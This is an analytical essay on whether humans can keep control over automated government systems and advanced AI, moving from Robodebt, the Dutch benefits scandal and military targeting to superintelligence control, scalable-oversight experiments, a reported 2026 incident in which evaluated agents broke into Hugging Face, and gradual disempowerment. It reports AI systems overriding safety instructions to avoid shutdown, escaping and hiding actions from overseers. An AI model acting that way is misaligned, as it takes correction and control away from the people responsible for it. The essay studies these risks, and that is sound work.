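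The same investigation cleared Scott Morrison, who was minister for social services in 2015 and later prime minister. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’: robodebt victim’s despair* reports that it blamed the departments for his failure to see that the advice was misleading. The Federal Court took a harsher view of ministers in general. The opening summary of its June judgment, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), lists "ministerial incompetence" and the failure of ministers and officials to find out that the scheme was unlawful. Ministers can ask for written advice on whether a scheme is legal, even though they can't spot every misleading document.

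People who did have the information lacked the authority to stop the scheme. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the scheme continued even though tribunal members rejected income averaging in numerous cases and several oversight bodies held inquiries. A tribunal ruling could cancel one person's debt, but the department did not appeal these rulings, so no higher court had the chance to settle the question for everyone.

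According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, public criticism was already heavy by the end of 2016, almost three years before the government stopped relying on averaging alone. In November 2019 the government conceded a test case in the Federal Court, and in 2020 it reduced the debts to zero and settled a class action. In June 2026, nearly eleven years after the scheme began, the court approved a further A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

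### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority, which paid childcare benefit, used a self-learning model to score applications for risk and sent those with the highest scores to an official to review. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the model treated lack of Dutch citizenship as a risk factor, and that the official was not told why an application had scored highly. Officials therefore started with a suspicion they had no way to test.

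The officials also had no milder option than demanding full repayment, even if they thought it excessive. As the tax authority and the courts then read the law, a parent who could not prove that they had paid a small part of the childcare costs had to repay the whole year's benefit, often thousands of euros. The harm to tens of thousands of parents came as much from the law as from the model.

As in Australia, someone inside the government saw the problem early. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote a memo saying that the authority had treated one group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on the memo, which became public only in 2020. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families, whose benefits the authority had begun stopping in 2014.

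People outside the tax authority restored control. Journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL kept investigating, as did two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten. In October 2019 the country's highest administrative court abandoned the all-or-nothing reading of the law. The families in the Ombudsman's report had waited about five years for that change. A parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

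### Good decisions that nobody can follow

Many of the decisions in these scandals were wrong, but the philosopher John Danaher argues in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) that automated decisions can lack legitimacy even when they are good. "Algocracy" is his word for a system in which algorithms structure and constrain how people govern. In his view, public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in the procedure and understand it, and heavy reliance on opaque algorithms makes both harder.

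Someone who judges governments purely by results will reject the first premise. Danaher answers with the political philosopher David Estlund's argument against rule by experts. Even if some people know better than everyone else, that alone does not give them the right to rule, and the same applies to software.

A harder objection is that people already accept many decisions they cannot follow. Few citizens could explain how a central bank sets interest rates, and if every citizen had to understand every procedure, no modern state would be legitimate. But other economists can follow the bank's reasoning and dispute it, and a parliament can hear both sides. So a more plausible requirement is that somebody independent can understand a decision well enough to challenge it. A claimant who is refused because her income in March was above the limit can reply with her payslip, but if she is told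 only that her score was 0.83, she has nothing to dispute, even if the refusal was correct.

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, an AI assistant from the state's online services portal, as minister for public procurement. He promised that its tenders would be free of corruption. The government didn't explain how people would oversee Diella or prevent someone from manipulating it, and the decree made Rama responsible for its creation and operation. In December 2025 a court put the director of the state agency that had developed Diella under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. The allegations concerned people. Calling Diella a minister left power with people and did nothing to control those who build the software, choose its data and write the tender rules.

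### Twenty seconds, and Stanislav Petrov

In April 2024 the magazine *+972* published accounts by Israeli intelligence officers of Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving it, mostly to check that the target was a man. The magazine's sources said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. At that pace and error rate, an officer could approve 180 targets an hour, about 18 of them wrongly marked. The army denied this account and said analysts examined each target independently.

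Kahn and colleagues think the reports of approval within seconds were probably wrong. Citing later reporting in the *Washington Post*, they say that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If so, people made the important decision when they set that level. An officer who then confirmed each target would have had little left to decide, however long each confirmation took.

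American forces have also sped up targeting. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using an AI system called Maven, could match a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 support staff. In the 2026 war against Iran, Maven reportedly got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Commanders can use the time saved to think longer about each target or attack more targets, and the United States struck thousands in a short period.

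It isn't clear that haste alone causes automation bias, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, describes the evidence on time pressure as mixed. But twenty seconds is far too short to check whether a target is a militant, even if it is enough to check whether the target is a man.

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when its computers reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile. They then reported four more, all with high confidence. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm, though he later said he had been far from certain. He was right. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds.

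Petrov had only minutes, but he had a single question to answer. He also had evidence from outside the satellite system. Ground radar showed nothing, and he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. As an engineer, he knew the satellite system was new and had faults. His job was to report what he believed, so his superiors would hear his judgement as well as the computer's output. By contrast, if the reports about Lavender are accurate, the approving officers were working through a long list, had little evidence of their own about each man, and served under commanders who had already accepted the error rate. People are also more likely to question an alarm that might come once in a career than the hundredth target of the day.

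Petrov's story may make human judgement look better than it is, because people remember him for being right. In July 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

Petrov overruled a machine to hold back, while the crew overruled one to attack. A military could let any responsible officer stop an attack that the system recommends, but require further confirmation before anyone attacks something the system has identified as civilian. This would not remove the risk, since the Soviet leadership could have lost several minutes because of Petrov's report if the missiles had been real.

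## Whether the less able can control the more able

Stanislav Petrov could doubt the Soviet computers because he knew their faults and had evidence from outside the satellite system. Someone overseeing a superintelligence would seldom have either advantage. Anthony Aguirre's *Control Inversion* argues that people are on course to build superintelligence and could not control it. Aguirre lists five requirements for meaningful control, ranging from understanding the system to being able to shut it down in an emergency. He thinks such control is out of reach because the system would win any contest with its overseers, because it would be too fast and complex to direct even if it cooperated, and because competition would push companies and governments to hand over control.

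The five requirements set a high standard. A minister who can't follow the benefits software, but can change its rules and switch it off, fails one of them and still has a good deal of control. So the arguments have to show that people could not redirect or stop a superintelligence, as well as that they could never understand it.

### A contest with a cleverer opponent

People have to compete with a system for control when it has a reason to avoid being controlled. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) explains why most highly capable systems would have such a reason. A system told to reduce pollution cannot do so after somebody turns it off, so it has a reason to prevent the shutdown. Money and influence would also help it achieve almost any goal. According to Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, a preliminary report by the United Nations' scientific panel on AI noted that systems in laboratory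 tests had already overridden their own safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

A reason to resist doesn't always lead to resistance. A civil servant who wants to finish a project has a reason to ignore an order to cancel it, but most would obey, because they also care about obeying or fear the consequences. Engineers might likewise build a system that accepts correction even when that sets back its other goals. Aguirre grants that complete obedience is conceivable but says nobody knows how to produce it. The premise is therefore partly a forecast that engineers will not learn how in time.

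Ability also doesn't decide every contest. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models write programs to play a game in which two players take turns counting upwards by one to four numbers, and whoever says 21 wins. A player who starts with 1 and then says 6, 11 and 16 wins whatever the opponent does. A ten-year-old who knows this and goes first would beat a superintelligence. But nobody has such a winning strategy for running a country, where the more able side can look for moves the other side has never imagined.

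Aguirre adds that people would lose whatever constraints they started with, which is doubtful as a general claim. A prisoner who is cleverer than the guards usually stays in prison, because the walls still hold. The equivalent for AI is "boxing", which means cutting a system off from the outside world. But Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues point out in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) that complete isolation could also mean giving up the system's enormous potential benefits. A boxed system could not govern. Software that runs welfare benefits, for example, has to start and stop payments, and it could misuse any power it needs for this work. Aguirre's argument is therefore stronger for a system that runs a state than for a sealed one that only proves theorems.

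### Too different to command

Aguirre argues that even if engineers produced a perfectly willing system, the difference in speed, complexity and depth of thought would make control either impossible or meaningless. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, describes in the newsletter *Import AI 435* how this would happen in the slow executive's company. The well-meaning staff would find ways to work around a boss who was hardly ever available, and would gradually take over the decisions.

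*Keep the Future Human* compares a person commanding a superintelligence to a fern controlling General Motors. Even if the bylaws required the company to do what the fern wants, the fern would control nothing. The comparison is weak in one respect, because a fern can't tell anyone what it wants. A patient who knows no medicine can tell a surgeon not to amputate a leg, and will know afterwards whether the surgeon listened. Ashby's law doesn't rule out such control, because a willing regulator can supply the variety that its controller lacks.

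The charge that control would be meaningless is harder to answer. An order to halve homelessness leaves almost everything else undecided. If the system finds a thousand ways to do it and shows the minister three, it has rejected 997 before the minister chooses. The system's advice may also influence what the minister asks for. Aguirre expects the advice to be good so often that the human role may shrink to clicking "yes, go ahead".

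By Chin and colleagues' definition, the minister has control if he or she could still get something quite different tomorrow. With a truly willing system, the minister could, and so would still have control but might never use it. An outsider would find it hard to tell whether the minister had unused control or had lost it, unless the minister occasionally refused the advice and saw what happened.

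Aguirre argues that competition would lead people to give control away. The head of a company whose rivals all use AI advisers may feel unable to manage without them, as may a commander whose enemy has them. People could still keep control if a rule bound all the competitors. The pressure also varies a great deal. An army has less choice than a ministry that pays disability benefits. No rival ministry competes to pay a country's benefits, so a government could keep human decisions there, though it would spend somewhat more and take longer.

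Aguirre does not claim that control is strictly impossible. *Control Inversion* allows that people might control a superintelligence through formally verified systems, which come with a mathematical proof of how they behave, if developers extended the systems' abilities slowly and with extreme care. This would require reversing current practice almost completely. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre writes that the impossibility of control "approaches a mathematical fact", but adds in a footnote that the formal results are less thorough and less well vetted than those in pure mathematics.

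### What the halting problem rules out

Alfonseca and colleagues published one of the best-known formal results in a journal in 2021. It builds on a theorem that Alan Turing and Alonzo Church proved independently in the 1930s. Some programs finish and others run for ever. For example, a program that counts upwards until it reaches a number that is both odd and even will never finish. The halting problem is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program will finish. The theorem states that no program can do this correctly in every case.

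Suppose somebody had written a checker that could correctly determine whether any program will finish or run for ever. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker reports. If the checker reports that the program will finish, it runs for ever, and if the checker reports that it will run for ever, it stops. Either report is wrong, so the checker cannot exist.

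Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect test for harm would also solve the halting problem:

- Suppose a harm checker can always tell whether running a program would harm people.
- Take any program, T, and put it inside a larger program that first runs T in isolation, where it can't hurt anyone, and then does something harmful.
- The larger program reaches the harmful step only if T finishes.
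- By reporting whether the larger program is harmful, the harm checker would therefore reveal whether T finishes. Since no program can do that for every T, no harm checker can be right about every program.

The proof is valid, but it has little to do with intelligence. Rice's theorem, a more general result, applies to every property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. For example, no checker can determine for every possible payroll program whether it will ever pay somebody twice. Employers can still use payroll software because they only need to know about the program they use. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) likewise notes that an algorithm may still solve the halting problem for some inputs.

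The result also depends on a demanding definition of containment, under which the control strategy must block every harmful program and allow every harmless one. Without the second requirement, the problem becomes much easier, because a safety authority could refuse any program that came without a proof of safety. It would turn away many harmless programs, but it would admit no harmful ones as long as the proofs were sound. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) suggest a similar approach in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They would build AI from a limited set of operations already proved to be aligned and require it to stop after a finite number of steps.

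Alfonseca and colleagues did consider restricted programs. They replied that formal verification worked only for narrow uses such as train scheduling, whereas a superintelligence meant to fight epidemics or poverty would have to take in the state of the whole world. This was a judgement about engineering in 2016, not part of the theorem. They illustrated the difficulty with "busy beavers", tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before they stop. At the time, there were about 40 candidates with only five internal states that nobody had managed to prove run for ever. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. No method can settle the question for busy beavers of every size, but people can sometimes settle it for a particular program with enough work.

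In the proof, programmers have already defined "harm". A ministry using a governing system would face the more basic problem of defining it, and people disagree about whether refusing a claim, or cutting a benefit to pay for a hospital, counts as harm.

*On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) draws on several fields to argue that people cannot fully control advanced AI. Nobody fully controls a ministry either, so the practical question is how much partial control would achieve, and experiments can help answer it more than impossibility proofs can.

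### Weak overseers against strong systems

Engels and colleagues tried to measure how an overseer's chances fall as the gap in ability grows. They had language models play four games, in which one side tried to get away with something and the other side tried to prevent it. They then rated the players with Elo scores, a system from chess. An overseer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(gap / 400)),

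where the gap is how many points better the opponent is at that game. With no gap, the overseer wins half the time. At 400 points, the chance is 1/11, or about 9 per cent.

The games also differ in how much general ability helps each side, so the researchers compared the models' scores in each game with their scores on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots. From this they estimated how often an overseer would succeed against a system 400 points above it in general ability.

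| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group by discussion | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two arguing models is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that a model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

The rate for Debate is much higher than the other three, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. All four rates fall further as the gap grows.

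These estimates come from simplified games played by models from early 2025 or before. The researchers told the models to deceive, and a model that deceives on instruction may behave differently from one that has learned to deceive. In Wargames, a third model narrated the story and decided whether the AI had escaped. In 12 per cent of the transcripts, the narrator introduced the same scientist, Dr. Anya Sharma, for the AI to manipulate. So the game may have partly tested which model could tell the narrator a better story.

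The games still show that the task matters as well as the gap in ability. In Debate and Wargames, greater general ability helped the overseer but hardly helped the opponent. In Backdoor Code, it helped the opponent more. More able models produced a working fault more often, though they were no better at hiding their faults. A government that can choose how to oversee a system should therefore look for tasks in which extra ability helps the overseer more than the opponent.

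A more hopeful idea is to use trusted AI to oversee AI. People check a system slightly more able than themselves, that system checks a slightly more able one, and so on. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight and give formulas for when it helps. Suppose the top system is 800 points more able than the first overseer, and the task gives an overseer a 400-point advantage over an equally able opponent. In a single step, the overseer is effectively 400 points behind and wins about 9 per cent of the time. With four steps of 200 points each, every overseer is effectively 200 points ahead and wins 76 per cent of the time. All four have to win, so the chance of success is 0.76⁴, or about 33 per cent. Four steps gives the best result, and with eight the chance falls to 27 per cent.

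If the task gives overseers no such advantage, a single step succeeds about 1 per cent of the time and four steps only 0.3 per cent. Adding overseers then mainly adds points where oversight can fail.

Aguirre thinks the whole plan assumes what it needs to prove, and returns to the example of the fern. Suppose a fern charms a first-grader, who writes instructions for a second-grader to look after it, and so on up to the head of General Motors. The company will do what its managers and shareholders care about, regardless of the instructions. This is a good objection to a chain that only passes on instructions. It is weaker if each overseer can test the next system and reject it, although, judging by the estimates from the games, many of those tests would fail.

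Chains of this kind would also have to succeed repeatedly, as new systems replace old ones. If each new generation brings a 10 per cent chance of permanently losing control, and a new one arrives every year, the chance of still having control falls below half within seven years. If the risk is 1 per cent, this takes 69 years. A state that replaced its governing system less often would take longer to reach that point, as long as each replacement was no riskier.

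### Ministers and their experts

People who think control is possible can point out that less able people often direct more able ones. A finance minister with no training in economics may appoint the governor of the central bank, and voters who know less than either of them can dismiss the government. Aguirre accepts something like this for AI at roughly human level, because the world already has many very clever people who are "more-or-less manageable".

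Ministers manage experts without understanding everything they do. They can ask a second expert, who may be keen to find the first one's mistakes. They can dismiss an expert, who then has to find another job. Experts also have limited skills and time, so a general who is skilled at war can't also run the courts, the newspapers and the central bank.

These advantages carry over to AI only in part. A hundred copies of one model will probably share the same mistakes, so they do not amount to a hundred independent opinions. A ministry could buy systems from rival companies, but those systems may have learned from much of the same data. The ministry can stop using a system only if it has a replacement or can do the work without one. In place of pay, the philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested rewards that people control, but Alfonseca and colleagues note that he also worries the system might not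 trust people to deliver them. And a superintelligence's skills, by definition, would not be narrow like a general's.

Ministers don't always control their experts. In the Robodebt affair, officials of ordinary ability put a misleading proposal before the cabinet. A more able adviser could presumably mislead ministers more easily.

But people with less expertise than the officials also helped to expose the scandals in Australia and the Netherlands, because they could see the results. A tenant knows that she has lost her home even if she can't follow the software that stopped her benefit. This is probably the best reason to expect that the less able could keep some control. Judging a system by its results works when harm appears quickly and happens to people who can complain and get a hearing. It would work badly for a pension reform whose effects appear after thirty years, or for a system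 that could also influence what people hear about its results.

### Checking and making

Solving a sudoku can take an hour, but checking the solution can take a minute. If checking work is generally easier than doing it, people might be able to supervise work they could not do themselves.

Mathematics gives the clearest examples. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The program that checks such a proof needs none of the ability that went into finding it, because it only confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules.

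People still have to check exactly what the proof establishes. The September result concerns a fluid under a smooth outside force. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a proof for the case with no outside force only in November, as the mathematician Terence Tao described in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026). Anyone who overlooked the force condition in September would have wrongly taken a correct proof to cover the case with no outside force.

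AI is starting to write proofs about software, as it has in mathematics. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. People had earlier spent 20 person-years verifying the core of a single operating system. This weakens the 2016 judgement that verification suits only a few narrow uses. But the proofs are about ordinary programs, not the neural network that wrote them, and each covers a particular property. One shows that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, but a program with that property could still unfairly refuse every claim from a left-handed person.

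*A Soft Landing into the Singularity* (Rivelli, 2025) proposes using this division of labour to govern. Advanced AI would write fixed procedures, people would check them and decide whether to adopt them, and ordinary computers would carry them out. The AI would never be in charge. People could take as long as they liked to check the procedures, which would not change afterwards.

Rivelli mainly worries that language models choose their outputs partly by chance, so direct rule by them could be whimsical. But consistency is not enough. Robodebt averaged people's incomes the same way every time, and its central rule was simple enough for a schoolchild to check, yet the government relied on it for more than four years. An AI might also write 50,000 rules that a person could understand individually, without anyone understanding their combined effect.

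### Policies that nobody can prove

Some parts of governing can be stated formally. For example, a ministry could ask for a proof that its software never pays less than the legal minimum or never uses a claimant's nationality. But no one could prove that the minimum is high enough, because there is no agreed formula for a good policy.

An auditor can check the sums in a plan to halve homelessness in five years, and a lawyer can check that the plan is legal. But to find out whether it works, the government has to try it for several years and then estimate what would have happened without it. Checking something can even be harder than making it. An expert might need an afternoon to hide a loophole in a 900-page tax bill, and opponents might need months to find it.

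Other AI systems could help by acting as critics. A rival system that finds a loophole can point to the clause, which a person can read in five minutes. This is the basic idea behind Debate. It helps when a large question breaks into small ones that people can settle, but rereading a clause will not settle a disagreement between the critics about whether to spend money on the old or the young.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change. If they are right, governments may have more time than the results in mathematics suggest, because much of governing is open-ended. AI would then surpass people first in the work that people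 can check most easily.

The same difference could cause trouble later. If a system becomes much better than ministers at open-ended policy, they will have no quick way to confirm that it is better, or to tell better advice from advice that is only more persuasive. They may also be tempted to make policy verifiable by replacing an aim with a number, such as better health with shorter waiting times. A system could then meet the target perfectly without achieving the aim, much as Wiener's factory produced bottles.

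### How evaluators judge current systems

Current judgements concern systems well short of superintelligence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is very unlikely in the company's models. If it did exist, the company rates it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. The report also lists reasons for doubt, including that the models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. It includes Claude's own review of the risk assessment.

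Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three researchers at the evaluator METR, then examined these claims in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards or to the models' training. They called Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it removed nothing.

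Their reason matters more here than their verdict, because a system that is safe because it isn't able enough to do great damage doesn't show that less able people can control a more able one. That reason may also not hold for long. In November METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again judged the risk from the models of mid-July to be low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

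In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, the UN's scientific panel, a group of 40 independent experts, devoted its first brief to the incident. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel uses "loss of control" to mean that people cannot "reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI system that acts on its own. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said that researchers had long warned of three conditions for this: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. In his view, all three had now come together outside a laboratory.

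People did stop the agents. But the definition depends on whether control is reliable, and the panel concluded that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could control more capable agents. The immediate lesson it drew was that basic cybersecurity had been neglected. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI would stay controllable.

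In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the panel blamed the wrong party. In their view, the system did what its makers built it to do. If a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways to reach it and enforces few limits, they say, harmful shortcuts are the logical result. They also warn against treating the text a model produces as a record of its intentions. They would rely on corporate liability, which needs no contested theory about catastrophe. The panel does discuss liability in its brief, but raises difficulties over causation, what counts as reasonable care and losses too large for one firm to cover.

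Tucker and colleagues are right that blaming a breach on the agents can excuse a company too easily. But the two diagnoses are compatible, as they were for the Challenger accident. OpenAI presumably did not want its agents to break into another company, so by Chin and colleagues' definition it was not in control of them, whether or not the agents had anything like intentions. Careless engineering could explain that lack of control. If so, better engineering might be enough to control today's agents but not much more able ones.

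Liability gives companies a reason to take more care, but it is a weaker remedy when a state runs the system. Australia's government agreed to compensate the victims of Robodebt, and the money comes from taxpayers, who include many of the victims.

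## Losing influence without a takeover: gradual disempowerment

Somebody noticed when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. People could also lose control of a state gradually, without such a break-in, while every AI system does roughly what its users ask. A treasury might buy software that forecasts better than its economists, an army might buy drones that need fewer pilots, and a minister might start asking an AI adviser how to word a bill. Each step may be sensible, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that enough of them could leave people unable to influence the economy, culture or the state, possibly permanently.

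*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) had already described a slow catastrophe of this sort. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, but nobody can find out by trial and error whether Alice would help create the society Bob wants. Christiano expected AI to widen the gap between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not, so that a police force might become very good at reducing reported crimes without preventing more crime. He was describing what happens if engineers fail to make AI systems try to do what people want. Kulveit and colleagues think such a catastrophe could happen even if engineers succeeded with every system.

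### Why institutions serve people at all

Kulveit and colleagues start from the premise that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, though never completely or automatically. People steer them openly by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Less obviously, institutions also serve people because they can't work without them. A coffee chain pays its baristas because it needs them, and the baristas spend their wages on bread and shoes that other people make. A state needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and even a dictator needs police officers who follow orders. The paper cites the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this need made states more inclusive. A government that wants skilled workers and willing soldiers has reason to build schools and extend political rights.

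Indispensable people have influence only if they can withhold what others need, for example by striking, refusing to pay taxes or refusing to fight. Slave owners depended completely on their slaves' labour but gave them no say.

The next premise is that AI could end this dependence. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work. An AI that could do nearly all intellectual work could do the new jobs too. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise and then collapse before automation is complete. If the model is right, rising wages just before the collapse would look like evidence that no collapse was coming.

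A government's financial interest in its citizens could shrink well before all their jobs disappeared. Suppose a government raises 80 per cent of its revenue from people's wages and purchases. If bad schools and hospitals cut people's earnings and spending by a tenth, the government loses 8 per cent of its revenue. If AI companies later pay most of the tax and people's share falls to 10 per cent, the same cut in earnings and spending costs the government only 1 per cent.

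People's open means of control would weaken at the same time. A strike costs an employer little if software does the work, and a boycott matters less when households account for less of the spending. Everyone could still vote, but ministers may come to rely on AI to advise them on what laws to pass, draft those laws, and even interpret existing ones. An election might then replace the minister but change little else. A government that ignored the result would need fewer officers and clerks who might refuse to cooperate, and better surveillance could help it stop protests before they started.

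### Poorer, or only less important

Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for a future in which people stay well off but have less and less influence over society as a whole. Suppose total spending in an economy is 100 dollars and households account for 70 of them, roughly the American share. Total spending then grows to 1,000 dollars, mostly because AI companies buy chips, electricity and services from one another. Household spending doubles to 140 dollars, but its share of the total falls from 70 per cent to 14 per cent.

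In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. This could happen without anyone intending it, if AI companies outbid households for land and electricity. If a family used to spend half its income on food, rent and heating, and those prices rise fivefold while its income doubles, the basics now cost 2.5 times its old income, but it has only twice its old income to spend.

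*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) draws this route as a flowchart in which capable AI comes into wide use, people lose their jobs, and they can no longer afford to live. It places much of the remedy late in this chain, in managing how AI enters society and providing for people's needs. Meeting those needs could prevent absolute disempowerment but would do less about relative disempowerment, because a family can live comfortably on a grant and still be unable to stop the government from cutting it.

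The philosopher Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three forms of disempowerment:

- Domination means that somebody has illegitimate power over others. A basketball coach who trains a team with the players' consent has power over them but doesn't dominate them.
- Incapacitation means that people lose the ability to build a good life, including getting food and shelter and forming friendships.
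- Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation.

Bales applies these terms to AI systems that seize power and sets gradual routes aside, but they also help describe a gradual loss of influence. Relative disempowerment is mostly disenfranchisement, and absolute disempowerment adds incapacitation. Neither requires domination, just as rising prices can push a family out of its home without anyone trying to control the family. Gradual disempowerment could therefore be harder to oppose than a dictatorship, because there is nobody to overthrow.

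Bales also points out that one party can become more capable without making others less capable, as when a researcher finds a cure for cancer. A large AI economy is therefore not in itself evidence of disempowerment. It matters whether that economy takes resources people need, and whether people can still change what it produces.

### Why it could be hard to hold back

People who saw this happening might refuse to hand over any more, but Kulveit and colleagues argue, as Aguirre does, that competition puts those who refuse at a disadvantage. They add that employers pay minimum wages and social contributions for people but have few comparable costs for AI. Expectations can also speed up the change. If students stop training as translators because they expect AI to do the work, the resulting shortage gives companies another reason to use AI.

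Countries face similar pressure. Suppose two economies start at the same size. One keeps people in charge and grows by 3 per cent a year, while the other hands control to AI and grows by 10 per cent. After 20 years, the faster one is about 3.7 times as large. If this happened widely, the most powerful states would be those whose people had the least influence.

But a country can fall far behind without disappearing. New Zealand's economy is about a hundredth the size of America's, and New Zealanders still govern themselves. A company that can't cover its costs has to close, but a country can stay behind as long as nobody invades or coerces it. So the argument from competition is strongest for companies and for states with aggressive neighbours.

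Kulveit and colleagues also argue that drift in one part of society spreads to others. Economic power can buy political and cultural influence, as it did for the tobacco industry for decades. Fixing the problem in one place can move it elsewhere. For example, if wages disappear and the state pays everyone an income instead, people come to depend on a state that no longer needs them.

Their case about culture is more speculative. In the past, an ideology that ruined the people who held it tended to die out with them. If AI systems produce and pass on most writing, a harmful ideology might no longer die out this way. A small early example is Sydney, an emotionally volatile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Posts and news stories about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of text could get even another company's model to behave like it.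 This did little harm, and people can still choose what to read. That choice would protect them less if AI got much better at exploiting their weaknesses.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include feedback that makes matters worse but omit feedback that would slow the process. People who feel threatened organise, as English textile workers (the Luddites) did when they broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and as American screenwriters did when they demanded protection from AI in their 2023 strike. Jedlička also expects Europe, China and the United States to follow different paths because their institutions differ.

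This is a good criticism of any forecast in which nobody fights back. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of 33 parliaments, notes in its review of earlier research that citizens have views on the pace and terms of technological change and on compensation for those who lose out, so politicians would have some demand to respond to. But the screenwriters had leverage because studios still needed their scripts, whereas mill owners could replace the Luddites, whose revolt was soon over. Resistance probably has the best chance while people still have work to withhold.

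### What oil wealth does to states

Some governments already get most of their money from rents such as oil revenue rather than from their citizens' work. Political scientists call these rentier states, and Kulveit and colleagues use them as a partial preview of a state funded by AI. A government that doesn't tax people gives them less reason to take part in politics, and it can use its income to keep the army and the elite loyal.

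In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) make the same comparison, but they write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent heavily on their citizens. The mistake matters because Saudi citizens have received free education and health care from a king they cannot vote out, which is much closer to relative disempowerment than to absolute. Foreigners do most of the private-sector work and have even less say than the citizens, so an economy can depend on people's labour without giving them political influence.

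Norway is the best-known counterexample. It adopted a constitution in 1814, and by 1913 both men and women could vote in national elections. The country already had competing parties, independent courts, a free press and a working tax office when oil companies made the first big discovery off its coast in 1969, so voters could argue about how to use the money before anyone had used it to buy their obedience. Norway put much of it into a public fund and continued to tax its citizens heavily. In Saudi Arabia, prospectors struck oil in 1938, six years after the kingdom took its present form as an absolute monarchy, and the money strengthened the monarchy.

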